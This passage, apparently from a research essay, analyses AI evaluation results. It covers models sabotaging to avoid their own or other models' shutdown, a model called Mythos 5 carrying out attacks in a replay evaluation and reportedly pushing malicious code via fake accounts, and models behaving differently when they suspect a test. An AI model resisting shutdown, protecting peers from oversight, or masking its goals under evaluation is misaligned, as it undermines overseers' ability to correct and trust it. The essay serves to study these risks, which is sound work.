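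Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later DeepMind result in which sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. It also reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that their prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Pressure to complete a task therefore probably doesn't explain every case.

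### Disbelief, suspicion and search

A model does not necessarily treat a fact written into its input as true. The clarifications in the AISI replay were in a summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, and Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about the contradiction. A model that gave more weight to the plan than to the corrections would have continued, still holding its false belief. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task would more often appear in the system prompt or the user's message, and the shutdown trials suggest that where they appear can matter.

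A model's suspicion that its situation is artificial can make its goal look worse or better than it is. The model may attack because it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated and expects no victim, or it may hold back because it suspects a test of its conduct. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the replay runs, so the first problem probably had little effect on its results. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs in the larger evaluation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis because of similar suspicions there.

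The second problem affects the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less than Mythos 5 and recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs in the larger evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models' goals improved or only their ability to recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

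Both research teams also relied on text that the models produced, which may not mention the belief in question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replay contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have predicted harm and ignored it, predicted no harm, or made no prediction. If a probe could recover from a model's activity whether it represents a person as real, researchers could read this during the attack instead of asking in a separate conversation. They could then edit the representation and see whether the attack stops, as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban.

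Neither study varied the amount of search, which for a language model could mean how long it reasons before acting. Järviniemi and colleagues ran almost every model at its maximum reasoning setting. They found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications as an attack went on, but the situation also changed from turn to turn. A cleaner experiment would start from the same summary every time and vary only the length of the reasoning. If longer reasoning led the model to conclude more often that its target was simulated, the reasoning itself would be producing the false belief. The model would be finding convenient errors in its own predictions, much as a planner finds plans whose value its world model overestimates.
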